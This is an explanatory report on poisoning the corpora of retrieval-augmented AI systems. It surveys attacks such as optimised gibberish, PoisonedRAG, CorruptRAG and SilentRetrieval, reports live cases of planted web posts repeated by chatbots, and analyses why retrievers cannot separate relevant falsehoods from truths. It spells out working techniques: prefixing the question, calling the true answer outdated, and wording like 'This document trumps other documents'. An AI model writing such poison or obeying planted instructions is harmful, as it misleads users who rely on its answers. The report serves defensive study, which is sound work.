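# Fluent poison passages and the limits of defending a retriever against them

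## How does a retrieval system pick passages, and who can plant one?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) builds question-answering systems around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. On its own, a language model answers from what it learned in training, which stops at some date and leaves out private documents. A RAG system first searches a collection of documents, called its corpus, for relevant passages and gives them to the model to answer from. Web assistants such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews work this way, as does Microsoft's Copilot for offices, which searches a company's own files.

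This design makes the system's answers depend on whoever wrote its documents. An attacker who can add a document to the corpus can try to change those answers. Researchers call this corpus poisoning, and the added text a poison passage. Early poison passages were strings of odd tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) that were easy to spot. This report examines the claim that an attacker does not need such strings, because an ordinary, on-topic passage containing a false claim ranks high for the same reason a legitimate passage does. If that is right, a defense that uses only the passage and its ranking has little evidence for detecting the poison, so protection has to come from other signals or from later steps.

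### One question, from start to finish

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes an early and influential version of the design, and uses the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The system does most of its work before anyone asks the question. It cuts its documents into passages; Karpukhin and colleagues cut English Wikipedia into about 21 million blocks of 100 words. A neural network, the passage encoder, turns each passage into a list of numbers called its embedding (768 numbers in their case), and the system stores the embeddings in an index.

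When the question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a list of the same length. The system then scores every passage against the question. The simplest score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Many systems use the cosine instead, which divides out the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions count:

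cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The cosine runs from −1 to 1 and equals the dot product when every vector has length 1. Suppose embeddings had two entries instead of 768, and the question's embedding were (0.6, 0.8). A passage about Sala Baker, the actor who played the villain Sauron, at (0.8, 0.6), would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. One about the films' shooting locations, at (1, 0), would score 0.6, and one about tax forms, at (0.8, −0.6), would score 0. A system that keeps two passages would keep the ones about Baker and the shooting locations.

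The system keeps the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k. Karpukhin and colleagues had in mind a k of 20 to 100, while *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), a study of attacks on technical and encyclopedic corpora, gives three to five as common in production. The system pastes these passages into a prompt with the question and a standing instruction, and the language model writes the answer. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defenses, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) write this step as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where a generator F produces the answer y from the question q, the retrieved passages R(q, D) and the instruction prompt P. The corpus D affects the answer only through R, so a document outside the top-k has no effect on it.

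Because the two encoders work separately, the system can compute all the passage embeddings in advance, which makes searching millions of passages fast. This separation also means that the score depends only on the text of the query and the passage, not on who wrote the passage or when it entered the collection.

This kind of retriever is called a dense retriever. The older alternative is keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, which gives higher scores to passages that share words with the question. BM25 would have trouble matching the Sala Baker passage to its question, because "villain" and "bad guy" have no word in common. Some systems combine the two methods. Thornton's test system scales both scores to between 0 and 1 and ranks passages by α × (vector score) + (1 − α) × (keyword score), so α = 1 means pure vector search.

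### How a retriever learns what is relevant

Nothing in the dot product itself makes a high score mean "relevant". Training does that. The developers collect pairs of queries and passages that belong together and adjust the encoders until such pairs score higher than mismatched ones. For a question q with a relevant passage p⁺ and several irrelevant passages p⁻, Karpukhin and colleagues minimise

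loss = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) ]

where sim is the dot product. The fraction is the relevant passage's share of the total. With one irrelevant passage that scores equally well, the share is 0.5 and the loss 0.69; once the relevant passage is two points ahead, the share is 0.88 and the loss 0.13.

The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) explains that a model learns little from irrelevant passages that lie far from the question, whereas "hard" ones force it to make finer distinctions. Karpukhin and colleagues got their best results when the irrelevant passages for each question were the relevant passages of other questions plus one hard passage, which BM25 ranks high but which does not contain the answer. Their retriever put a passage with the answer in the top five for 65.2% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real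 Google queries, compared with 42.9% for BM25.

The training recipe has since grown in scale without changing much. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, trained Alibaba's retrievers with a refined version of the same loss, first on about 150 million pairs generated by a language model and then on about 12 million of the better ones. In both projects, the label on a pair records whether the passage is relevant to the query. Karpukhin's relevant passages usually contained the correct answer, since they came from question-answering datasets, but the training did not deliberately contrast them with passages containing a wrong answer.

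### Who can add a document

Many corpora take in text from people the operator does not know. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) lists open channels such as publicly editable wikis and forums, crawled web pages, user uploads, and customer support tickets. *DenialRAG* (2026) adds private sources such as enterprise wikis and knowledge that a company imports from third parties. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), the defender controls everything except what the documents contain, and the attacker controls the content of sources that it owns or has broken into.

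Volunteers often revert malicious Wikipedia edits within minutes, but dataset builders work from periodic snapshots, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker can time an edit to land just before one is taken. That paper is about training data, but a RAG corpus built from a snapshot, as Karpukhin's was, has the same weakness. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that attackers could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents this way.

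Planting a passage on the open web is even easier. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a post on his own blog that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that does not exist. Futurism reported that Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT repeated the claim within a day, but that Anthropic's Claude did not. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* describes a more systematic test at Fudan University. The researchers first recorded which sites ten AI search tools cited, and found that six to ten of each tool's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users. They then used ordinary accounts to post articles about a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol" on nine sites, and eight of the ten tools cited a post within a week.

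Planted passages about an invented concept should be easy to get cited, because no honest passages compete with them. Yet the team also invented a keyboard, and the four English-language tools (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google AI) cited none of the posts about it that week. The test can't show why, because topic, competition and type of question all changed together. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that scammers are already planting fake customer-service numbers for chatbots to pass on, in a campaign against 374 brands by the researchers' own count.

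Not every corpus is this open. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which tests an attack that uses one document per question, assumes that the attacker can write to the corpus and leaves open whether any particular deployment allows it. Pathak and Sharma assume that the operator does not check where documents come from. A company that indexes only manuals approved by its own staff closes most of these routes, but a dishonest or careless insider could still add or approve a poisoned passage.

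### What the attacker wants and knows

In the threat model of Zou and colleagues, which others have largely copied, the attacker picks a target question and a target answer. Their example is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The attacker can insert a few passages per question but cannot read the rest of the corpus, inspect the language model or query it. In most versions the attacker also cannot delete legitimate documents or change the user's question.

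Settings differ mainly in what the attacker knows about the retriever. A white-box attacker has its weights and can compute exactly how each change of wording would affect the score. This access is plausible because many systems use public retrievers. NVIDIA's ChatRTX, for example, shipped with a retriever that anyone could download. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and, in the strict version of Zou and colleagues, cannot send the retriever test queries either. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) calls this the realistic case, since it covers anyone who can edit a shared wiki page or upload a file. A black-box attacker can still test passages elsewhere, as in *ToxicRAG*, where the attacker writes them with a language model and tries them on a stand-in system before planting them.

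Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, optimised passages against one retriever and tried them on others. The passages were retrieved for fewer than 0.5% of queries when the second model was a close relative, and for none when it came from a different family. In principle, an attacker who writes plain prose on the right topic does not depend on a particular retriever's weights in this way.

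Some studies also assume that the attacker knows the defense. Such an adaptive attacker adjusts the passages until they get past it. Pathak and Sharma's attacker, for instance, knows the retriever, the filter, its threshold and the queries the filter tests each new document against.

### Two conditions and four measures

Zou and colleagues named two conditions that a poison passage must meet. The retrieval condition is that the passage enters the top-k for the target question. The generation condition is that the language model gives the target answer when it has the passage, which Zou and colleagues check with the poison passage as the only context. Suppose an attacker wants a system to name Gandalf as the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*. The passage must first outscore the k-th best honest passage about the question. In Pathak and Sharma's corpus of 100,000 documents, with k = 10, this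 meant exceeding a cosine similarity of about 0.68. The passage must then lead the model to answer "Gandalf".

A passage can be retrieved without changing the answer. One that merely repeats the question would get a very high retrieval score but have no effect, because it contains no answer. A poison passage that changes the answer when retrieved alone may fail next to four honest ones, so many attackers plant several. *TriShieldRAG* notes that the falsehood holds the majority once more than half of the top-k passages are poison. In the Fudan test, live products sometimes linked to planted posts without repeating the planted details. From the day each tool first cited one of the Cactus Gravity posts, Grok linked to a post in 30 of 32 answers, but only 53% of its answers contained a planted detail. Perplexity linked to a post in 13 of 35 answers and repeated no planted details.

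Four measures recur in the literature.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (HR@k) | Share of target queries for which a poison passage enters the top-k | Zhong and colleagues got one passage into the top 20 for 84.2% of test questions, against a retriever called Contriever |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of target queries that meet the study's criterion of success, usually that the system gives the attacker's answer | Zou and colleagues reached 97% with five passages per question among 2.7 million honest texts |
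| Perplexity | How surprising a text is to a language model; low values mean fluent, predictable text | Thornton gives 20–40 as typical for web text and 50–80 for technical documentation, measured with the small model GPT-2 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of legitimate documents that a defense wrongly flags | Pathak and Sharma set their filter to 1%, or about 50 of the 5,000 legitimate documents they used to calibrate it |

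The first two are easy to confuse because authors use the names loosely. Zhong and colleagues call their 84.2% an attack success rate, although it measures only retrieval, with no language model involved. A 90% success rate can therefore describe quite different damage in two papers.

Perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ)), where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens, given the ones before it. If the model gave every token a one-in-thirty chance, the perplexity is 30. A filter that flags every document catches all the poison, so its false-positive rate, the share of clean documents it flags, matters too. On Karpukhin's 21 million passages, even a 1% rate would mean throwing out about 210,000 clean ones.

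### False claims and planted instructions

Attackers can also plant documents that contain instructions to the language model, such as "when someone asks this question, output that answer". Tran and colleagues distinguish this attack, called indirect prompt injection, from corpus poisoning, in which the planted document serves as misleading evidence. Both attacks require the document to be retrieved first, and *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a planted document can push legitimate evidence out of the top-k before any instruction takes effect.

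This report is about planted passages that make false claims, not ones that give the model instructions. The distinction matters in practice because an instruction addressed to a machine looks out of place in a document, which makes it easier to detect. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested defenses designed for prompt injection against both kinds of passage. A safeguard in the prompt against planted instructions cut the success rate of injected commands from 78% to 63%, while the rate for passages that asserted a false answer stayed at 94%. A second defense, in which a language model screens the text, was highly effective against the commands but made little difference to the false assertions.

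The line between a false claim and an instruction is not always clear. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) staged an attack on Copilot in an invented clothing company, where an employee called Eve put a sales report with false figures on the shared drive. The report was fluent and on topic, and it easily met the retrieval condition. But when Eve's director asked about sales, Copilot presented her version and the genuine one side by side, with links to both, and the researchers counted the attack as a failure. It succeeded once a document also contained phrases such as "This document trumps other documents", which is grammatically a claim but functions as an order. These phrases kept the genuine report out of the answer.

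## What do poison passages look like?

Poison passages carry an attacker's false claim, and they differ mainly in how they get a retriever to select them. *Optimised gibberish* is a string of tokens that a search procedure put together to score high against a retriever, whether or not a person could read it. *Optimised fluent poison* comes from a similar search that also has to keep the text readable. A *plain relevant falsehood* is an ordinary passage on the right topic that states something false and was not tuned against any retriever.

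Research on poisoning dense retrievers started with gibberish passages in 2023 and moved towards fluent ones. Passages that simply state a falsehood got less attention, and the best early measurement of them comes from a baseline in a paper about a stronger attack.

### Optimised gibberish

Zhong and colleagues wanted passages that a retriever would return for as many questions as possible, including questions they had never seen. They took a set of training questions and searched for the text a with the highest average similarity to all of them:

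maximise (1/n) Σ sim(qᵢ, a)

Here q₁ to qₙ are the questions and sim is the dot product of the embeddings. The search changes a passage by swapping tokens, following an earlier method called HotFlip, because text can't be adjusted by small amounts the way training adjusts a network's weights. It starts from an ordinary passage, picks a position and uses the retriever's gradients to estimate which other tokens would raise the score most there. It then tests the promising ones and keeps the best. To cover more questions, the researchers grouped similar ones and made one 50-token passage for each group.

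After 5,000 steps the passage is unreadable, though not random. The passage for a group of basketball questions contains "rookie", "russell" and "bulls" among words like "cinematography" and "parades".

Ten such passages reached the top 20 for 98.1% of test questions against Contriever, which had learned from unlabelled text. Retrievers trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages were harder to attack. Against the one that Karpukhin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions, a single passage never reached the top 20, and 50 passages reached it for 18.8% of questions. It took 500 passages, still a tiny fraction of the 2.7 million in the corpus, to reach at least half the questions for every retriever tested.

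The attack works so well on Contriever partly because the dot product, unlike the cosine, grows with the length of the vectors. A single passage's vector can't point towards hundreds of different questions, so the search raised the score largely by making the vector longer. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of all passage vectors, the success rate of 50 poison passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's ordinary top-20 accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. They warned that the cap might be less effective against passages aimed at a narrower set of questions.

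Gibberish also rarely meets the generation condition, since it contains no answer for the language model to repeat. When Zou and colleagues ran this kind of attack with five passages for each target question, the retriever returned the passages almost every time, but the system gave the target answer for only 1% of questions. Zhong and colleagues tried to make their passages carry a message by fixing a conspiracy slogan about chemtrails at the start and letting the search change only the rest. With the slogan, one passage reached the top 20 for 11.7% of questions, compared with 84.2% without it. Using ten passages raised the figure to 59.6%. The slogan was unrelated to the questions, so the remaining tokens had to make up for it.

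The passages' poor readability was a weakness that shaped later work. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2 to score Wikipedia passages and ten of their own poison passages, and the average likelihood per token separated the two groups almost perfectly. They did not expect this to last. They wrote that an attacker might build a preference for natural language into the search, as earlier researchers had done in attacks on text classifiers.

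### A passage in two parts

The retrieval and generation conditions can conflict. When Zou and colleagues planted passages containing only the question, the retriever returned them every time, but only 3% of answers on Natural Questions matched the target. So they built each passage from two parts joined end to end, one to get it retrieved and one to carry the false answer.

GPT-4 wrote the part of the passage with the false answer, in about 30 words. A language model then received this text as its only context, and if it did not produce the target answer, GPT-4 wrote a new version. On average, fewer than three requests to GPT-4 were enough.

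The other part depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker starts with the question and swaps tokens to raise the similarity score. A black-box attacker has no scores to work with and uses the question unchanged, because no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. The black-box passage reads as normal English with a question at the front, like an entry on an FAQ page. Because it isn't tuned against a retriever, it is close to an ordinary false passage on the same topic as the question.

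Zou and colleagues planted five poison passages per question and gave the model the top five retrieved passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA (whose questions draw on more than one Wikipedia article) and 91% from MS MARCO (web search questions with a corpus of 8.8 million passages). Each figure is based on 100 questions. Across eight language models, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

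The white-box version did no better with PaLM 2, at 97%, 94% and 90%, even though the retriever returned its passages slightly more often. The researchers suspect that swapping tokens made the meaning less clear, and that the intact question helped the model connect the claim to what the user had asked. An attacker who could copy the question gained very little from having the retriever's weights. The black-box attack also worked as well under cosine similarity as under the dot product, so the length cap that stopped Zhong's passages would probably not have stopped these.

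However, the success rates depend heavily on how many passages are planted and how many are retrieved. With five planted and five retrieved, 96% of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions were poisoned, so the model rarely saw a clean one. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more passages than they had planted, the success rate fell.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* argues that planting five passages is unrealistic because it takes more resources, is easier to notice, and outnumbers the honest evidence. For most of the 50 Natural Questions queries it checked, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. Its own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one passage per question.

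That passage also opens with the question, but the rest describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by newer data, because language models tend to favor recent information. In a second version, a language model rewrites the passage as smoother prose that can also affect answers to related questions. The attacker has to know the correct answer to discredit it, but for most factual questions the answer is easy to find.

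CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across three datasets and four OpenAI models. Zou's black-box attack, limited to one passage, succeeded on 52% to 83% in the same tests. The two attacks' passages were retrieved about equally often. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned CorruptRAG's passage for 98% of questions and Zou's for 99%, so the whole gain came from the generation condition. CorruptRAG's wording resembles the phrases that made Copilot ignore a genuine sales report in RoyChowdhury and colleagues' test, so its passages are close to the border between a false claim and an instruction.

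### Optimised fluent poison

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, did what Zhong and colleagues had predicted and put readability into the search. For a target question q, the attack looks for the passage d that maximises

sim(q, d) − λ · max(0, PPL(d) − τ)

PPL is the passage's perplexity under GPT-2, τ is a limit of 50, and λ, set to 0.1, is the penalty for each point above the limit. A passage with a perplexity of 45 has no penalty, while one at 60 loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. Qian chose the limit because 95% of genuine passages in Natural Questions have a perplexity below 48.6. The search also rejects any finished candidate above the limit.

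The attack starts from the genuine passage that already ranks first for the question. A search changes up to three tokens at a time, since replacing a noun may mean changing its adjective and verb too. A language model then adds a sentence that states the false claim in the passage's style. The edits come first to help the passage keep its rank, since the added sentence can lower its score.

Qian tested this with one passage per question against Contriever and rebuilt four earlier attacks under the same conditions, including GASLITE and Joint-GCG. GASLITE tunes a passage for retrieval under a fluency constraint, and Joint-GCG tunes one against the retriever and the language model together. The table gives the results on Natural Questions, with a corpus of 361,000 passages. A second model, GPT-4, judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim.

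| Attack | HR@10 | Judged ASR | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 72.3% | 38.4% | 847.2 |
| Zou and colleagues | 78.6% | 48.2% | 412.6 |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 44.1% | 38.6 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 62.8% | 156.3 |
| Qian | 84.6% | 57.5% | 32.4 |
| Honest passages | – | – | 28.4 |

On the full MS MARCO corpus of 8.8 million passages, Qian's attack had a hit rate of 81.3% and a judged success rate of 54.8%. The poison passages had a perplexity of 33.1, compared with 30.2 for honest text.

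The attack's success depended very little on writing strange text. With a budget of 30 instead of 50, the poison passages' average perplexity fell to 24.7, lower than that of honest passages, and the hit rate was still 76.3%. Relaxing the budget to 80 raised the hit rate only to 87.9%.

The perplexity of 412.6 for Zou's attack should be read with caution, because Zou and colleagues found that their passages overlapped heavily with honest ones in perplexity. Qian reports 12 minutes of computation per passage for this attack, which suggests a version that swaps tokens, whereas the black-box version takes almost no computation and leaves the question intact.

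Some of the judged success rates also look too high. Gibberish scores 38.4% here, but Zou and colleagues measured 1% by looking for the target answer in the output. When Qian tested edited passages without the false sentence, the judge still counted 21.3% of the answers as successes. Qian calls these successes incidental, and they suggest that some of the 57.5% would have occurred without the false claim. The column is therefore more useful for comparing attacks than for estimating how often one would work.

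A passage with low perplexity can still look suspicious to a human reader. Qian therefore had ten people with experience in language-processing research rate 600 passages for fluency, coherence, plausibility and suspiciousness. Of these passages, 150 came from honest sources and 150 from each of three attacks. A passage counted as flagged when its combined suspiciousness rating was at least 4 out of 5. The raters flagged 83.3% of Zhong's passages, 56.7% of Zou's, 14.7% of Qian's and 7.3% of the honest ones.

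The gap between 14.7% and 7.3% is the difference between 22 passages and 11. If readers were equally suspicious of both kinds of text, a gap this large would turn up about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.064). That narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, but it doesn't show that the two kinds look the same. The raters also found Qian's passages somewhat less fluent (4.03 against 4.52 out of 5) and less plausible, and Qian says a larger sample might well reveal a real difference. Most readers would still have let the great majority of these passages through.

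In a smaller test, three volunteers who had edited Wikipedia judged whether passages would survive a first review there. They thought 78% of Qian's would, compared with 34% of Zou's and 12% of Zhong's. Nobody submitted the passages to Wikipedia, where reviewers also see an account's history and the page around the edit.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, moved the optimisation from the passage to the writer. They took a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters and trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, to write poison for any question and target answer. The reward adds up several parts:

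- how well the passage matches the question, both in shared words and in the embeddings of three stand-in retrievers
- whether a stand-in language model gives the target answer after reading the passage
- whether the passage still works when the user words the question differently
- how fluent the text is, measured as negative perplexity

The training also splits passages at random points and rewards the better half, because real systems cut documents into chunks and may cut a poison passage in two. The attacker needs no access to the target system.

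Confundo succeeded 88% of the time on questions about the Harry Potter books, with one passage per question and Meta's Llama3-8b as the model. The next-best attack, AuthChain, succeeded 54% of the time with passages almost four times as long. Confundo's retrieval rate was also close to perfect on e5-base-v2, a dense retriever that was not used in training.

In this setup, removing the fluency reward made the passages less fluent and the attack weaker. Perplexity rose from 13.1 to 64.1, retrieval fell from 100% to 93%, and attack success with Llama3-8b fell from 88% to 72%. A defender therefore can't count on attackers having to give up effectiveness for fluency.

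The poison's perplexity of 13.1 is lower than the 23.4 that Hu and colleagues measured for the Harry Potter texts. Their printed example makes the same claim three times in slightly broken grammar, and repetition is easy for a language model to predict, so the lower perplexity doesn't mean that the poison reads better than the books. A person might find such a passage odd even though a perplexity filter wouldn't flag it.

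*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that shifts the embeddings of an existing document, instead of swapping tokens one by one, and uses a second network to turn the result back into text. The attack tries to keep the new embedding close to the original while making the tokens as different as possible, and the attacker doesn't need to know the users' questions. It takes under two minutes per document, about a quarter of the time of the fastest token-swapping method, and produces text with a lower perplexity.

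The attackers in this case, however, want the text to be useless. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when a user opens a top-ranked document and finds that it makes no sense, and they argue that such an attack does not need to go unnoticed. Judged by purpose, their documents belong with optimised gibberish, but their perplexity is closer to that of fluent text, so perplexity alone cannot identify which kind of poison a passage is.

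### Plain relevant falsehoods

The attacks above use computation to get a passage retrieved, or at least attach the question to it. With a plain relevant falsehood, the attacker does neither and just writes a passage about the subject of the question that gives the wrong answer. The blog post about eating hot dogs and the Fudan posts about the Cactus Gravity Protocol were of this kind, since their writers had no access to the retrievers inside the chatbots.

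Qian's method gives an indirect reason to expect this to work. Its first-stage search starts from a passage that already ranks first because an honest author wrote it about the subject of the question. The search only preserves enough of this advantage for the passage to still be retrieved after a false sentence is added.

Other results in the same paper also suggest that a passage's topic strongly affects whether it is retrieved. Starting from a random passage on the same topic, instead of the top-ranked one, lowered the hit rate by 6.3 points, while starting from a random passage anywhere in the corpus lowered it by 22.1. The hit rate in the second case was still about 63%, so an attacker with the retriever's weights can often get a passage retrieved even when the starting text has little relevance.

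An attacker without the weights has to rely on features that different retrievers all score highly. Qian's passages, tuned against Contriever, entered the top ten for 57% to 73% of questions on five other retrievers, two of them commercial. Zhong's gibberish hardly transferred. The tests differ, because each of Zhong's passages had to serve many questions and each of Qian's only one. Still, the most likely explanation is that gibberish exploits the quirks of one model, whereas nearly every retriever has learned to rank text about the question highly.

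One of Qian's results seems to contradict this. When Qian skipped the search and just added the false sentence to the top-ranked passage, the new passage was more fluent (a perplexity of 26.1, against 32.4 with the search) but entered the top ten for only 38.2% of questions. An embedding represents the whole passage, so one extra sentence can move it a long way even when the sentence fits the topic.

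But a sentence added to someone else's paragraph is a poor model of a plain falsehood, because a person who sets out to mislead can write the whole passage around the false answer. Zou and colleagues tested something much closer to this in a baseline they called a disinformation attack. They planted only the part of their passages that carries the false answer, leaving out the question in front. A language model wrote these texts for the target question, and the researchers checked that the texts could mislead a model, but they did not tune them against a retriever.

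| Dataset | Share of planted passages in the top five, without the question | With the question in front | ASR without the question | ASR with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 96% | 69% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 36% | 89% | 57% | 91% |

On HotpotQA, the plain falsehoods did as well as the full attack, possibly because a genuine Wikipedia passage often covers only part of a HotpotQA question, while a made-up passage can address all of it. On the other two datasets, the genuine passages competed more strongly, so relevance alone did not guarantee retrieval. Copying the question into the made-up passage takes a few seconds, and it roughly doubled the share retrieved.

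Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question here too, so the success rates overstate what one passage could do. The retrieval figures are more informative. 48% of the planted passages reached the top five, even though they competed with each other as well as with 2.7 million honest texts. A passage planted alone should do at least as well, since removing the other four can only improve its rank. The same reasoning gives at least 36% on MS MARCO and 99% on HotpotQA. These rates are high for a passage that requires no access to the retriever and no computation beyond writing it.

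Neither paper measured how often a lone plain falsehood would then change the answer, but the one-passage version of Zou's attack allows a rough estimate. That attack succeeded on 52% to 69% of Natural Questions, depending on the model, and the retriever returned its passage almost every time. If a plain falsehood worked equally often once retrieved, it would change the answers to between a quarter and a third of those questions (0.48 × 0.52 ≈ 0.25 and 0.48 × 0.69 ≈ 0.33). The true figure could be lower, because the copied question in Zou's passage may itself help change the model's answer, or higher, because the 48% retrieval rate is a minimum.

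## Why would a retriever fail to tell a relevant falsehood from a relevant truth?

Plain falsehoods get retrieved because of what a retriever learns in training and how little it has to go on when it scores a passage. The argument that nobody can fix this inside the retriever runs as follows:

1. Training teaches a retriever to score relevance.
2. An attacker can write text that is relevant.
3. In general, the query and the passage alone do not show whether a claim is true.
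4. Honest corpora contain the same kinds of text, including errors, outdated pages and minority views.

Conclusion: no rule that sees only the query and the passage can demote the falsehood without also demoting honest passages.

The results so far support the points about training and writing relevant text. Zou and colleagues' made-up passages often reached the top five without any tuning. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* gives the example of an attacker who cannot change the query or the retriever but publishes a page that repeats the terms of a scientific question and adds misleading text. But these points only explain why falsehoods get retrieved today. The claim that no better rule exists depends on what a retriever can infer about truth and what honest corpora contain.

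### The capital of France is Berlin

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, proposed two defenses that weaken the added words that make an irrelevant document retrievable. They concede that neither would stop a document that is relevant to begin with, such as "The capital of France is Berlin" for the query "what is the capital of France?" That document differs from the true answer by one word. They argue that no defense at the retrieval stage can stop this kind of poison, because retrievers learn only semantic similarity and because nothing identifies the document as poison until a language model generates an answer.

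The paper's Appendix A gives a second example. For the query "Where is Mount Everest located?", one document places the mountain between Nepal and Tibet and another places it in Spain. Both are semantically close to the query because both are about the mountain's location. Pathmanathan and colleagues reason that a retriever that returns the second document lacks the knowledge that the claim is wrong. They therefore recommend a defense at the generation stage. They add that anyone who wants to solve the problem inside the retriever should train it on more hard negatives, which are passages that it ranks high but should not.

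The appendix is more cautious than the main text. A retriever could in principle acquire knowledge it lacks, so the problem is not unsolvable by definition. The claim that nobody can classify such a document before generation is also too strong, because a person with an atlas could reject the Berlin sentence when it entered the corpus. But the example does show that relevance gives no reason to reject it.

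It is also an argument, not an experimental result. In the paper's tests, the attacker took three randomly chosen documents per query, which were treated as irrelevant, and added text to get them retrieved. Pathmanathan and colleagues justify this choice with the example of a dishonest seller who wants a product to appear in unrelated searches on a shopping site.

### How far apart can the two scores be?

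The geometry of embeddings limits how differently a retriever can score two similar passages. Let q be the query's embedding, p the true passage's and p′ the false one's, all with length 1. The difference between the two scores is q · p − q · p′, which equals q · (p − p′). A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, and q has length 1, so

|q · p − q · p′| ≤ ‖p − p′‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(p, p′))

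The last step holds because ‖p − p′‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖p′‖² − 2 p · p′, and both vectors have length 1. If the two passages have a cosine similarity of 0.995, their scores can differ by at most √0.01 = 0.1. So if the true passage scores 0.80, the false one scores at least 0.70. In Pathak and Sharma's corpus, where a passage needed a score of about 0.68 to enter the top ten, the false copy would get in.

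The actual gap is usually smaller. To reach the full 0.1, the query would have to point in the same direction as p − p′. It would then be almost perpendicular to both passages, which would score 0.05 and −0.05, so neither would be relevant. If the two scores average 0.7, the largest possible gap is about 0.07.

True and false versions of a text have embeddings with high cosine similarity. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, had a language model change one fact in each of thousands of short texts, for example replacing "magnesium" with "beryllium" in a physics abstract. In a small embedding model, the original and altered texts had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9919. At that similarity, their scores for the same query can differ by at most about 0.13. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) reports a mean of 0.91 for answers to questions altered in the same way,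 which allows a gap of up to 0.42.

Negating a sentence can even bring its embedding closer to that of another sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.96 between a sentence saying that funding "may be available" and one saying that it "may very well be available". Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

But the bound is tight only for near copies. A falsehood written from scratch may have a much lower cosine with every honest passage, so it could score much higher or much lower than they do. The bound also doesn't determine which passage scores higher.

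A detector may still tell false passages from true ones when a retriever can't, because the retriever ranks each passage by a single number, its similarity to the query, while a detector can use the whole embedding or the text itself. Suppose that one entry of a unit-length embedding were 0.03 for every true passage and −0.03 for its false version, and that all other entries were the same. The two versions would have a cosine similarity of 0.998, so the retriever would hardly separate them, but a detector that checked this one entry would always be right. A proof that no such signal exists would have to compare the whole distributions of honest and poison documents, for example by their total-variation distance.

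### Do embeddings reflect contradictions?

Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, tested whether retrievers distinguish a document from a version that makes the opposite claim. They built 63,372 such pairs from six existing retrieval datasets. For each claim that a document supported, a language model rewrote only the supporting words so that the document supported the opposite. In one document about a child's white blood cell count after an infection, "will return to normal" became "often remains elevated".

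For each pair, the researchers compared the two scores for the same query. They used BM25 and two recent dense retrievers, Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a small model from Jina.

| Retriever | Original scored higher, all pairs | Original scored higher, edits under 2% of the text | Median score gap, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 68.8% | 83.9% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 56.0% | 58.1% | 0.01 |
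| Jina | 52.2% | 56.3% | 0.01 |

A retriever that ignored the contradiction would score the original higher about half the time, and the two dense retrievers came close to that. The change also had little effect on their scores, with a median gap of 0.01. BM25's gap of 0.24 is on a different scale, so it is not comparable. BM25 did better, but it only counts words, so its advantage probably arose because the edits removed words that the original shared with the query. An attacker who writes a passage from scratch can keep those words.

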